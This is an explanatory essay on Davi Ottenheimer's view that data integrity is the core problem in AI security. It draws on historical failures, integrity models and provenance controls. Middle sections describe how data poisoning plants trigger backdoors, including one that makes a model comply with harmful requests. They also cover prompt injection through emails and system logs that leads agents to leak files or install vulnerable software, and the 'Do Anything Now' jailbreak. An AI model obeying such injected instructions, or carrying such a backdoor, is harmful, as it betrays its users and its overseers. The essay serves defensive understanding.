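# Davi Ottenheimer's argument that data integrity is the core AI security problem

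## Davi Ottenheimer's claim and what he means by integrity

Davi Ottenheimer, a computer security practitioner, argues that AI systems fail above all because nobody can vouch for the data that goes into and through them. He calls the missing quality integrity. Security courses have taught integrity for decades as one of three basic aims, but Ottenheimer thinks the profession has neglected it in favour of the other two.

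Ottenheimer's background is in corporate security rather than academic research. IANS's *Davi Ottenheimer*, a profile by an advisory firm that has him on its faculty, lists work at Yahoo and the database company MongoDB. It also lists a master's degree in international history, which may explain his interest in historical disasters. He now works at Inrupt, the company built around Solid, Tim Berners-Lee's protocol for personal data stores. Both IANS and RSA Conference's *Davi Ottenheimer* give his title there as vice president of trust and digital ethics. Bruce Schneier, the security writer with whom he wrote his fullest statements of the argument, also works at Inrupt, so both men have a commercial stake in one of the remedies they recommend.

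The three aims are called the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital record needs all three. Confidentiality means the patient's neighbour cannot read it. Integrity means it correctly lists the patient's penicillin allergy when a doctor checks. Availability means staff can open it when the ambulance arrives at three in the morning.

Ottenheimer's claim appeared in its strongest form in *IEEE Spectrum* in August 2025. In *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025) asked the field to stop treating integrity as an afterthought and to accept it as "the core organizing principle of AI security". Read literally, this means a designer would first ask whether the system's data and decisions deserve trust, then fit secrecy and uptime around the answer.

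He came to this position by looking at accidents. In August 2016 he gave a keynote on the great disasters of machine learning at BSidesLV, a security conference in Las Vegas. His abstract, *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote* (Ottenheimer, 2016), cites the death of a Tesla owner on Autopilot and blames people who focus machines narrowly and ignore safety controls. The word "integrity" does not appear in the abstract. A year later, in *2017 BSidesLV* (Ottenheimer, 2017), he reviewed learning errors of the Cold War and named data "robustness" as the urgent concern. "Integrity" appears in the title of a podcast from his time as MongoDB's head of product security, "Data Integrity and the Downfall of AI". According to Lord's programme notes, in *Digital Guardian Podcast Episode 11*, the conversation opened with how machine learning affects each part of the triad.

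He also spoke at the RSA Conference, a large annual security gathering, in 2017, 2019 and 2021. He and Schneier then published *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* in *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025 and the *Spectrum* piece five months later. Schneier's list of his essays on integrity includes a third joint piece, on Solid, which appeared between those two on Inrupt's blog.

### Narrow and broad integrity

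Much of the argument depends on how broadly one defines integrity. Schneier (2025), in *The Age of Integrity*, explains the narrow sense as the assurance that nobody has tampered with data in transit or in storage. His examples are all attacks, such as changing the balances in a bank's database or removing entries from a criminal record. In the broad sense, integrity means that data is correct from collection until deletion, through every use and transformation, so honest mistakes also violate it.

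In the *Communications* essay, Schneier and Ottenheimer add completeness and quality to the list. They compare an AI system to a scientific instrument, which gives useful readings only while somebody keeps it calibrated. Calibration preserves the link to ground truth, the facts that the data can be checked against.

In the hospital record example, if an intruder deletes the allergy, integrity fails in both the narrow and broad senses. If a nurse types the wrong drug and every computer then stores and transmits the entry unchanged, narrow integrity is intact, but broad integrity failed when the nurse made the entry. Encryption would not help because, as Ottenheimer and Schneier point out, encrypting corrupted data only preserves the error.

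An integrity breach in the broad sense therefore needs no attacker. Schneier reasons that a website that leaves personal data exposed has suffered a privacy breach even if nobody looked at the data, and that a system that cannot guarantee its data's accuracy has likewise suffered an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated anything. By that standard, a database could be in breach even if every entry in it were correct.

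Ottenheimer stretches the word "integrity" further when he writes alone. On his blog, he describes how workers watch and label intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses to train the company's AI. He calls what most people would consider a privacy scandal "the largest integrity breach in history", and immediately adds that it is "the system working as designed".

### Four kinds of integrity

The *Spectrum* essay divides integrity into four kinds. One is input integrity, which concerns the quality and authenticity of data entering a system. Ottenheimer and Schneier illustrate it with Facebook's global outage of 2021, which began with a single mistaken command that automated systems failed to catch. Their sidebar gives a clearer example in the Boeing 737 MAX, where a faulty sensor fed false data to the flight-control system, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until it crashed.

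Processing integrity means a system turns its inputs into outputs correctly. The main example is the 2003 blackout, which affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada and cost more than $6 billion. A control-room process had failed to refresh properly, and a process in that state can keep showing old grid data as if it were current.

In 1999, NASA's $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere because two programs used different units. Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, but NASA's navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds, a unit about four and a half times smaller. The error occurred in the handover between the programs, although the numbers in both were undamaged.

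Storage integrity means that information stays correct while a system stores it or passes it on. In 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights in the country because of one corrupted database file. The sidebar also describes an attack in which Russian hackers broke into the process that the company SolarWinds used to package its software and added malicious code. The code reached 18,000 customers, and nobody noticed the attack for 14 months.

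Contextual integrity, which differs most from the other kinds, is the appropriate flow of information according to the norms of its setting. In a hypothetical example, a smart speaker overhears a family's casual conversation and uses it to build advertising profiles. The recording may be accurate and unaltered, but the family never agreed to that use.

The three historical cases involved neither attackers nor AI. Most people remember them as losses of service (a site offline, a power cut, planes on the ground), and a conventional analyst might well file them under availability. Ottenheimer and Schneier sort failures by cause instead of by effect. A 2023 ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversations likewise appears in their sidebar as a storage integrity failure, though the people whose chats leaked would surely have complained about confidentiality. Sorting by cause is defensible,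 since an engineer has to repair the cause. It also lengthens the list of integrity failures by including cases that could be classed under confidentiality or availability.

### Why integrity should come first now

Ottenheimer and his coauthor use a short history of the Web to explain why integrity should come first now, though it did not in 1995. They compare the Web to a house, which first has to exist and then needs locks. People worry about the condition of what is inside only after that.

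Web 1.0, in the 1990s and early 2000s, was the period in which organisations rushed to put their material online. They wanted it reachable and cared less about its quality, so availability led. Web 2.0 brought shops, social networks and cloud services that ran on personal data, and confidentiality took over. Web 3.0 is the authors' name for a decentralised web in which people hold their own data and AI agents act for them, making payments and running infrastructure. (The label has had other owners. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog counted this as the third attempt at a "Web 3", after the semantic web and the blockchain.)

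The argument for focusing on integrity depends on whether a person or a machine is reading the data. A person who reads a false figure on a web page may notice the error. Ottenheimer and Schneier write that an autonomous system may miss the warning signs and may make the breach far worse by acting on the false data and passing it along. Their examples include cars that exchange data about road conditions. A false message can cause a collision before any human has read it.

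This last step is persuasive even without the earlier ones, because an agent that shops on today's centralised platforms runs the same risk from a false page as an agent on a decentralised web would. The earlier steps are more loosely argued. Ottenheimer and Schneier write that integrity was "largely lost along the way", and they blame platforms on which nobody feels responsible for what circulates. But security specialists were already complaining about the neglect of integrity before the Web existed.

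### How new the idea is

Integrity is an old idea, although Ottenheimer and Schneier write "It's a new idea", at least in the text on Schneier's site. That text may be missing a "not", since the next sentences give the undo button, the reboot and the checksum (a short number computed from data to reveal accidental changes) as examples. A few months earlier, Schneier had written that integrity "has always been important". SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), a report on a talk he gave that March, traces many digital integrity methods to the 1960s or 1970s.

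The formal theory dates from the same period. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force, at a time when computer security meant control over who could see classified information. Biba wanted equal control over who could change it. He assigned an integrity level to every subject, meaning an active program working for some user, and to every object, meaning a file or other store of data. An object's level depends on how much damage its sabotage could do. With i(s) for the level of a subject and i(o) for the level of an object, his strict policy has two main rules:

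- A subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- A subject s may write to an object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

So a program never reads from below its own level and never writes above it. If a program reads file A and then writes to file B, the program must be at or below A's level, and B must be at or below the program's. B therefore cannot rank higher than A. The same holds however many programs pass the data along, so contamination can spread to the same level or a lower one, but never to a higher one.

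An AI agent that reads an anonymous web page and then acts with its owner's full authority breaks the first rule. Biba called this sort of harm indirect sabotage, and he knew that the strict policy, which prevents it, would make many objects unreadable to programs that might use them. He also described a less strict version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read anything but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. He found its behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could lose the permissions it needed halfway through a job. According to lecture slides from UT Dallas, nobody has reported a real product that implements Biba's model.

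Biba deliberately defined integrity narrowly. He assumed that someone had already established that the system behaved properly, and he aimed only to keep it that way. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney called for a broader kind of integrity. They argued that work on data security had favoured confidentiality because the defence establishment needed it, and that commerce had suffered as a result.

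Their own model came from bookkeeping. In a well-formed transaction, data changes only through an approved procedure that either finishes or has no effect, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires every debit to have a matching credit. Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can easily commit fraud alone. For example, one employee requests a purchase, another places the order, a third receives the goods, and a fourth authorises payment. The model also requires procedures to validate or reject outside input and to keep a log.

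Thirty-eight specialists met in October 1987 to test the model, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) edited the results as *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. One of the rules in the report is that trusted data must be a consistent representation of the real world, and one of the working groups was titled "Correspondence of a System to Reality". The workshop therefore covered a good part of broad integrity almost four decades before the *Spectrum* essay. Integrity models are still taught, and the outline for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) lists both Biba and Clark-Wilson for an April class.

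Contextual integrity, by contrast, is a term the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004 as part of a theory of privacy. On her account, information carries the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, so a doctor may properly pass a patient's disclosure to a specialist but not to an employer. The smart speaker fits this account well, but Ottenheimer and Schneier's other contextual example, the image generator Midjourney, does not. Midjourney showed white men as chief executives whatever the prompt, but no one's information had gone to the wrong place.

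Researchers have begun to measure Nissenbaum's kind of integrity in language models. In August 2026 Schneier blogged about CIMemories, a benchmark in which a model's memory holds more than 100 details about an invented user and the model has to select the ones each task calls for. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, inappropriately revealed 0.1% of details with one task and 9.6% with 40. The figure reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. A traditional security team would have counted these leaks as failures of confidentiality.

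Ottenheimer and Schneier mostly broaden the scope of this older work. They treat tampering, honest error, faulty computation and misuse all as integrity problems, and in the *Communications* essay they trace such problems through an AI system's life: bias or corruption in the training data, new faults that arise during training even when the data is clean, changes in the environment that make a sound model unreliable, and output that nobody can verify. Clark and Wilson had argued for integrity in business computing, where people could approve a procedure before anyone used it. A language model takes in text that no one has approved, and no one knows how to approve the model itself as a procedure in Clark and Wilson's sense. The 2025 essays contain no rule for that situation as definite as Biba's two inequalities. Schneier's list of problems that still need research includes how to measure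 integrity and how to recover after losing it.

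## How bad data and hostile input corrupt an AI system

In their *Communications* essay, also published on Schneier on Security, Ottenheimer and Schneier trace errors from training data through the model and its execution to the output. They warn that a system without safeguards can produce "subtly flawed outputs that appear valid on the surface", and that each stage compounds the problems of the one before. The essay describes few mechanisms, but it is easy to see how an error could survive from one stage to the next.

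Suppose a company trains a hiring model on past decisions by managers who often rejected good candidates out of prejudice, then tests it on more decisions by the same managers. A model that has learned the prejudice will score well because the test data contains it too. Plain factual errors are also common. In their joint essay on Solid, on Schneier's site, Ottenheimer and Schneier cite a 2019 audit that found at least 40% of the personal attributes from data brokers "not at all" accurate. They also report that when the journalist Julia Angwin sent corrections to the major brokers, many of the errors came back within six months.

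Faults that arise in training itself are hard to find. A model is a huge collection of numbers, so a developer cannot spot faults by reading it and has to try inputs and check the outputs. A fault that appears only on inputs nobody tried will remain in the released product.

When a running system's surroundings change, no alarm goes off, because no component has broken. At the output stage, a person or another program may accept a wrong result and build on it. Schneier blogged about a language model that changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving a block of code between files. "Break" leaves a loop and "continue" starts its next round, so a statement meant to log an error became an infinite loop and crashed the system. Both commands are valid inside a loop, so a syntax check would probably have missed the change.

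### Who decides what is garbage

Ottenheimer thinks "garbage in, garbage out", programmers' stock phrase for bad results, poorly explains machine learning failures. He gave his reasons in an interview at the 2019 RSA Conference. According to Spark in *Machine Learning Failures*, a newsletter that accompanied the interview, a person has to decide what counts as garbage, and that choice can greatly change a system's accuracy and biases.

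A team preparing street footage for a driverless car might throw out clips of people crossing far from any crosswalk, treating them as untypical noise. Every remaining clip would be accurate, so a search for errors would find none. The car would still be worse at handling people who cross there.

In slides for a 2023 RSA talk, Ottenheimer gives the example of American intelligence tests from the early twentieth century. He calls them bias by design and ties them to the eugenics movement's campaign against immigration. The bias came from what the designers chose to count as intelligence, so the results would have been biased even if a clerk had recorded every answer correctly.

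A medical record that lists the wrong drug is garbage whoever looks at it, so Ottenheimer's objection has limits. It applies to choices without such an obvious standard, like which examples to collect and which labels to use, and machine learning involves many of these choices.

### The farmer's hat

In 2012 the US Army nearly killed an Afghan farmer because of the colour of his hat. Ottenheimer tells the story in *Lessons of Afghanistan*, on his blog flyingpenguin, and again in the blog's 2023 slides, *Pentesting AI*. The Army was hunting a cell leader known for a purple hat, and the surveillance system matched him to a man on a tractor. Aircraft were on their way when an operator called Kevin, who knew the leader's face, build and gait, objected that this was someone else.

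After commanders called off the strike, the operators replayed the video. Kevin explained that for a short time around dawn, the imaging system reads colours differently from how it does during the day. It had registered the farmer's hat as purple, which led to a series of further links.

The colour label was wrong, although nobody had altered the footage and nothing in Kevin's account suggests that any was missing. Later steps could not have exposed the mistake if they worked only from the label "purple" and never checked it against the light that had reached the camera. Kevin could catch it because he did not need the hat to recognise people. The design is also partly to blame, because a system that identifies a man by his hat will fail even with a perfect camera whenever somebody else wears purple.

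Ottenheimer did not witness any of this. The passage he quotes appears to come from Annie Jacobsen's reporting. Her book *First Platoon* came out in 2021, and an excerpt in *Wired* dealt with the data-analysis company Palantir in Afghanistan. If so, the account is independent of Ottenheimer, but it still relies on one operator's word. It also attributes the misreading to the imaging system, while Ottenheimer criticizes Palantir's software and concludes, "If you doubt Palantir, you're probably right." One averted strike cannot support that conclusion, because it does not show how often the software was correct.

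The same passage raises a worry about missing data. If the strike had gone ahead, someone might have deleted the video that showed the error. Kevin said he had no control over what was saved or deleted, which was up to the intelligence staff.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ottenheimer calls the death predictable in his slides. He points out that the software classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, and that Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

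The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms both facts and includes a log of how the software labelled her. Radar detected her first, and the later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
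| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software used an object's label and previous positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions. A woman was walking steadily across the road, but her label kept changing, and each time the software treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

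The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, preventing the crash would have required harder braking than the design permitted, and the software was not built to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

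The driving system reported no sensor failure on that trip, and nobody had tampered with its raw measurements. But its labels were wrong, and it was designed to discard an object's history whenever the label changed, even though that history might have corrected them. The constant relabelling should itself have been a warning, but without the history, the path-planning software had little chance of using that warning. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

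This counts as a failure of broad integrity because the error was in how the system processed its data. Making the sensor readings impossible to forge would not have prevented the crash. The NTSB also put more emphasis on the operator and Uber's safety management than on data processing. It named the human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

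Both companies considered Volvo's braking system incompatible with the self-driving system, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Such a backup would probably have saved her without any improvement in the data.

### The ChatGPT histories

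On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users began to find unfamiliar conversations in their histories, some in languages they did not speak. In flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, Ottenheimer asked whether users could ever prove that a stranger's chats listed under their names were not theirs, a different problem from the privacy leak most people saw. He imagined the police arriving at a user's door with the logs. His RSA slides from the following month list the event as a breach of both confidentiality and integrity.

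OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache, a fast temporary store. Requests went out on a shared connection in one queue and answers came back in another. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the type the next request expected, the server accepted it as valid, even though it belonged to someone else. A change OpenAI made that night had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

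The records were sound, but they went to the wrong people. The server checked what kind of data had arrived but not whose it was. OpenAI's repair included a check that cached data matches the user who asked for it, which is an ordinary integrity control. OpenAI also could not restore a few hours of chat history.

The leak was narrower than Ottenheimer and Schneier later suggested when they wrote that other people's chats appeared in users' interfaces. OpenAI said users could see the titles of another person's chats and possibly the first message of a new one. ITPro's *ChatGPT privacy flaw exposes users’ chatbot interactions* reported that the chats' contents did not seem to be accessible. The same bug may have exposed payment details, such as the last four digits of a card, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window.

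Ottenheimer also speculated that ChatGPT might have made up the strange histories and leaked nothing. OpenAI's explanation of the March 2023 incident rules that out. He returned to the idea early in 2024, in flyingpenguin's *ChatGPT Generating Fake History and Leaking Passwords*, after another user found conversations he had not written. OpenAI blamed attackers who had used compromised accounts, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Data Leak Exposes User Conversations and Credentials* (2024). Neither case shows a company fabricating a customer's history.

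His question about proof does not depend on the speculation. OpenAI identified the affected users by comparing its logs with other internal sources, but an ordinary user has no such logs and would have to take the company's word. Ottenheimer's employer, Inrupt, made the same concern part of its sales pitch that August. *Gen AI will fail until we hold it accountable* (2023) asks whether chat histories will become "inauthentic" through faulty infrastructure, and offers Solid as the solution. This case fits his argument best of the three because the missing control was a check on the data itself.

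### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also exploit the same weaknesses. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting material there, or in another source of training data, to make the resulting model misbehave. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

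Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. One earlier experiment assumed 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so larger models seemed harder to poison. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share matters (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each size had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

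The team hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To allow for chance, the team trained every configuration three times. It also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, for a total of 72 models.

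The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and they treated an increase of more than 50 as a clear sign of damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect depended on the documents' share of the training data, an attacker would have needed roughly 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. Under the earlier assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000.

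Ottenheimer had been making a similar argument for years. The notes to his 2019 podcast appearance include the claim that a very small amount of data can ruin the rest, and that a small infection can spread until it has corrupted everything. The experiment supports the claim about quantity but not the one about spreading, because the poisoned models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. This is arguably worse for a defender, since a completely broken model would never reach customers.

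Anthropic acknowledged that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safety rules. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters. An attacker would still have to get specific pages into the training data, and the backdoor would have to survive later training and any targeted defences. Anthropic thinks access to the data was always the bigger obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

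Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors that did more than produce gibberish. They poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and taught the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

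Data can corrupt a model even when a reviewer has read every line and found nothing wrong. In July 2025 Schneier blogged about subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers picks up the preference, provided both started from the same base model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data, so checking each batch separately can miss the danger.

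### Prompt injection

Poisoning has to happen before or during training, whereas prompt injection works on a finished model, through text the model reads while performing a task. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain a hidden instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The assistant may follow that instruction as if it came from the user.

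This happens because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one long sequence of tokens. In an essay on Schneier's site, Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that no mechanism exists to mark which tokens have authority. Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. A well-written database program treats whatever a customer types into the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model is useful largely because it can follow instructions in ordinary prose, and the attacker's instructions are also written that way.

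Schneier and Raghavan doubt that prompt injection can be solved with today's models. An attacker can copy the special markers a developer puts around untrusted text, or claim the higher rank if the developer ranks some instructions above others. Adding a second model to check the first gives the attacker another target. An injected instruction can also outlast its original message, because an assistant that summarizes a long conversation to save space may include the instruction in the summary. Deleting the history would remove the injection but also lose useful context.

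They also describe an attack that combines injection with poisoning. Someone plants coded instructions on web pages, waits for a developer to train a model on them, and activates the behaviour through an ordinary conversation, possibly years later. Their flat statement that fine-tuning preserves backdoors is harder to accept as a general rule, because the German backdoor did fade, though slowly, under further clean pretraining.

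Ottenheimer's 2023 slides already listed prompt injection under integrity, but their main example was "Do Anything Now", a user-supplied prompt that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. In that case the user is the attacker, and no outside text is passed off as the user's. The examples in the *Spectrum* essay are closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection. They are prompts hidden in emails, documents and websites, which Ottenheimer and Schneier call failures of input. Narrow integrity can be intact in such an attack, because an email may arrive exactly as its author wrote it, from the sender's real address, and still take over the assistant.

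Attackers can also plant hostile text in records that don't look like messages, such as system logs. In August 2025, Schneier blogged about AI agents that read a computer system's logs and repair apparent faults. Researchers sent the system requests designed to cause errors, which put misleading text in the logs. The agents then took harmful action, such as replacing a program with an older version that had a known weakness. In this case, the researchers found a defence that reliably blocked the attack. A filter can strip out whatever does not belong because logs, unlike email, have a regular structure and contain little text from users.

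## Provenance, signatures and accountability as remedies

Web pages and emails lack the regular structure that lets a filter clean up system logs. Most of the controls Ottenheimer and Schneier recommend check the provenance of content, the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it, rather than judge the content itself. They write in the *Spectrum* essay that the tools for this already exist, which is largely true, but it is less clear how much those tools can prove.

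### What each control checks

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma produces a completely different number. A developer who records a file's hash on Monday can compute it again on Friday, and if the numbers match, the file is the same. The match gives no evidence about what happened to the file before Monday, and it proves nothing if an intruder could replace the recorded hash along with the file.

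A digital signature guards against that intruder. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign this exact file. The signer may still be dishonest or mistaken, or a thief may have the private key. In the SolarWinds attack, the hackers added their code before the company signed its updates, so customers received malware with a genuine signature.

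Anyone checking a signature also has to know whose key it is. On today's Web, central certificate authorities usually confirm this. A decentralised identifier is an address that leads to a public key under its owner's control, without any central authority. The owner proves ownership by signing a random challenge. Ottenheimer and Schneier compare these identifiers to passports, which overstates what they prove. A government confirms who a passport holder is, but a spammer can create thousands of these identifiers, and each one alone shows only that the same key-holder has returned.

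Verifiable credentials add an issuer's signed statement about a person, who keeps it and shows it to whoever needs it. In *Breaking Bad AI*, his slides for a 2020 RSA talk, Ottenheimer gives the example of a government issuing a licence that a service later verifies. A valid credential proves that the issuer made the statement and that nobody has changed it. If the issuer recorded the wrong date of birth, the credential will show the wrong date wherever the person uses it.

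An audit trail is a log of who changed what, and when. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and someone outside keeps a copy of the latest hash, nobody can secretly delete or reorder entries. Such a log would have eased Kevin's worry that someone might erase the video of the farmer without a trace. But it contains only what people and programs enter. If the nurse types the wrong drug, the log records the mistake with the nurse's name and the time, so the hospital at least knows whom to ask about it.

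Ottenheimer and Schneier also want to separate training data from a model's outputs. Otherwise, if a hiring model favours one sort of candidate and the company hires those people, the next version of the model would learn from those hires. A company can label its own model's output and exclude it from training, but it cannot reliably do so for text on the public Web that other people's models generated.

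### A signed corpus of 10 million documents

Suppose a developer collects 10 million documents for training. It computes a hash hᵢ for each document dᵢ, puts the hashes in a list L and signs the list. At 32 bytes per hash, L takes up only 320 megabytes. Before each training run, the developer checks two conditions:

- H(dᵢ) = hᵢ for every document, where H is the hash function.
- The signature on L is valid under the developer's public key.

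If an intruder changes a sentence in a document after collection, the document's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list. If the intruder also replaces the hash in the list, the signature check fails. The developer can then restore or discard the file.

Now suppose that a company that wants chatbots to recommend its worthless supplement supplied 250 of the documents, the same number that reliably planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiment. The company wrote the pages, signed them with its own key and never altered them. The misleading pages pass every check and have better provenance records than most honest pages on the Web.

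Provenance becomes useful once somebody notices praise for the supplement in the model's output. The developer can trace one suspicious page to the key that signed it, then remove everything else signed with that key, including pages that looked harmless. The existing model's parameters already reflect those pages, so the developer also has to retrain it on the cleaned corpus or resume training from a copy saved before the pages went in, either of which could be expensive. The company could have made the search much harder by using 250 different keys.

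A signature therefore establishes authenticity, meaning that a text comes from its stated source, but that source can still publish falsehoods. Readers of Schneier on Security raised versions of this objection in comments on the *Communications* essay. müzso wanted "and Authenticity" added to the title. Gert-Jan asked what use it is to know that nobody altered information from an unauthenticated source, and thought that even authentic sources would need a reputation. He also asked where he could find the essay's "verifiable truth". A third reader pointed out that generative models invent things even when all their training data is clean.

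Ottenheimer and Schneier never claim that a signature makes a statement true. They partly address this limit by asking for "diversity in input channels for cross-validation" as well as signatures for input integrity. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a signature on the faulty sensor's readings would have been valid, but comparing them with readings from the aircraft's second sensor of the same kind would have exposed the disagreement. Provenance helps with such comparisons because it can show whether sources are independent; for example, fifty websites that copied one press release should count as one source.

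Cross-checking works best for data such as sensor readings and prices. Sources can share a mistake, as data brokers probably do when they buy from one another. A model can also combine true sentences into a false one, and catching that requires checking the output against something outside the model.

### The governments' version

In May 2025, the NSA and other security agencies from the US, Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly published *AI Data Security*. The controls it recommends overlap heavily with Ottenheimer's. They include hashes, a signature from whoever makes each revision, and an append-only ledger of changes. It also advises developers to check a database's certificate whenever they access the database for a training run, and to abort the run if the check fails.

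The agencies also describe an attack that hashes can stop. Some image datasets, such as LAION-2B, are lists of links, and the domains behind some of those links have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the images. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs roughly $1,000, and for one dataset $60 was enough. If the curator published a hash of each original image, a developer can discard any download that does not match.

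Hashes do not help against an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the snapshot's hash would match the vandalized text. Analysts estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have seen them.

Pages crawled from the open Web have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. The agencies propose accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites, which is similar to Ottenheimer and Schneier's diversity of channels. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot vet it. They also acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, cannot show whether the content is true.

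The agencies encourage relying on certificate authorities to establish trust, while Ottenheimer and Schneier want to avoid a "vulnerable central doorman". The agencies also write more about confidentiality, including encryption and data classification.

Some of their advice is outdated. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but in the poisoning experiment five months later, far more clean text did not stop the attack. They also treat sudden changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of attack, but this test would miss a dormant backdoor.

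### Turning it off and resetting it

Ottenheimer also demands that people be able to reset a product and turn it off when prevention fails. In his 2020 slides, he asks whether a product's mistakes can "be reset easily" and whether its owner can shut it down without loss. In his 2023 slides on flyingpenguin, he makes "turn it off" and "reset it" the two safety baselines for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems.

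He illustrates the need with a computerised anti-aircraft gun that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007 while an officer tried and failed to stop it. His figures for the gun conflict. According to the 2023 slides, it emptied its twin 250-round magazines in an eighth of a second, too fast for any off switch to help. The 2020 slides give a rate of 550 shells a minute, at which 250 rounds would last about 27 seconds, so a working switch might have saved lives.

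The 2020 slides present Solid as an example of reversibility, because a user can withdraw an application's access to personal data. They use identifiers and credentials to illustrate the off switch, presumably because people who hold their own credentials keep them after a service closes. Withdrawing access stops an application from reading the data again but, as with the supplement pages, does not undo what a model has already learned.

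### The case for Solid

A Solid pod is a personal data store whose owner decides which applications may read or change its contents. The owner logs in through an identity provider, the application receives a token, and the server checks the token against the permissions the owner has set. These checks establish that the application has permission, but not that the data is correct.

Inrupt, which employs both authors, sells products built on Solid. Ottenheimer has also promoted the protocol in his own name. In flyingpenguin's *Paul’s Security Weekly #753*, he describes Solid as an upgrade to the Web that can "solve for data integrity".

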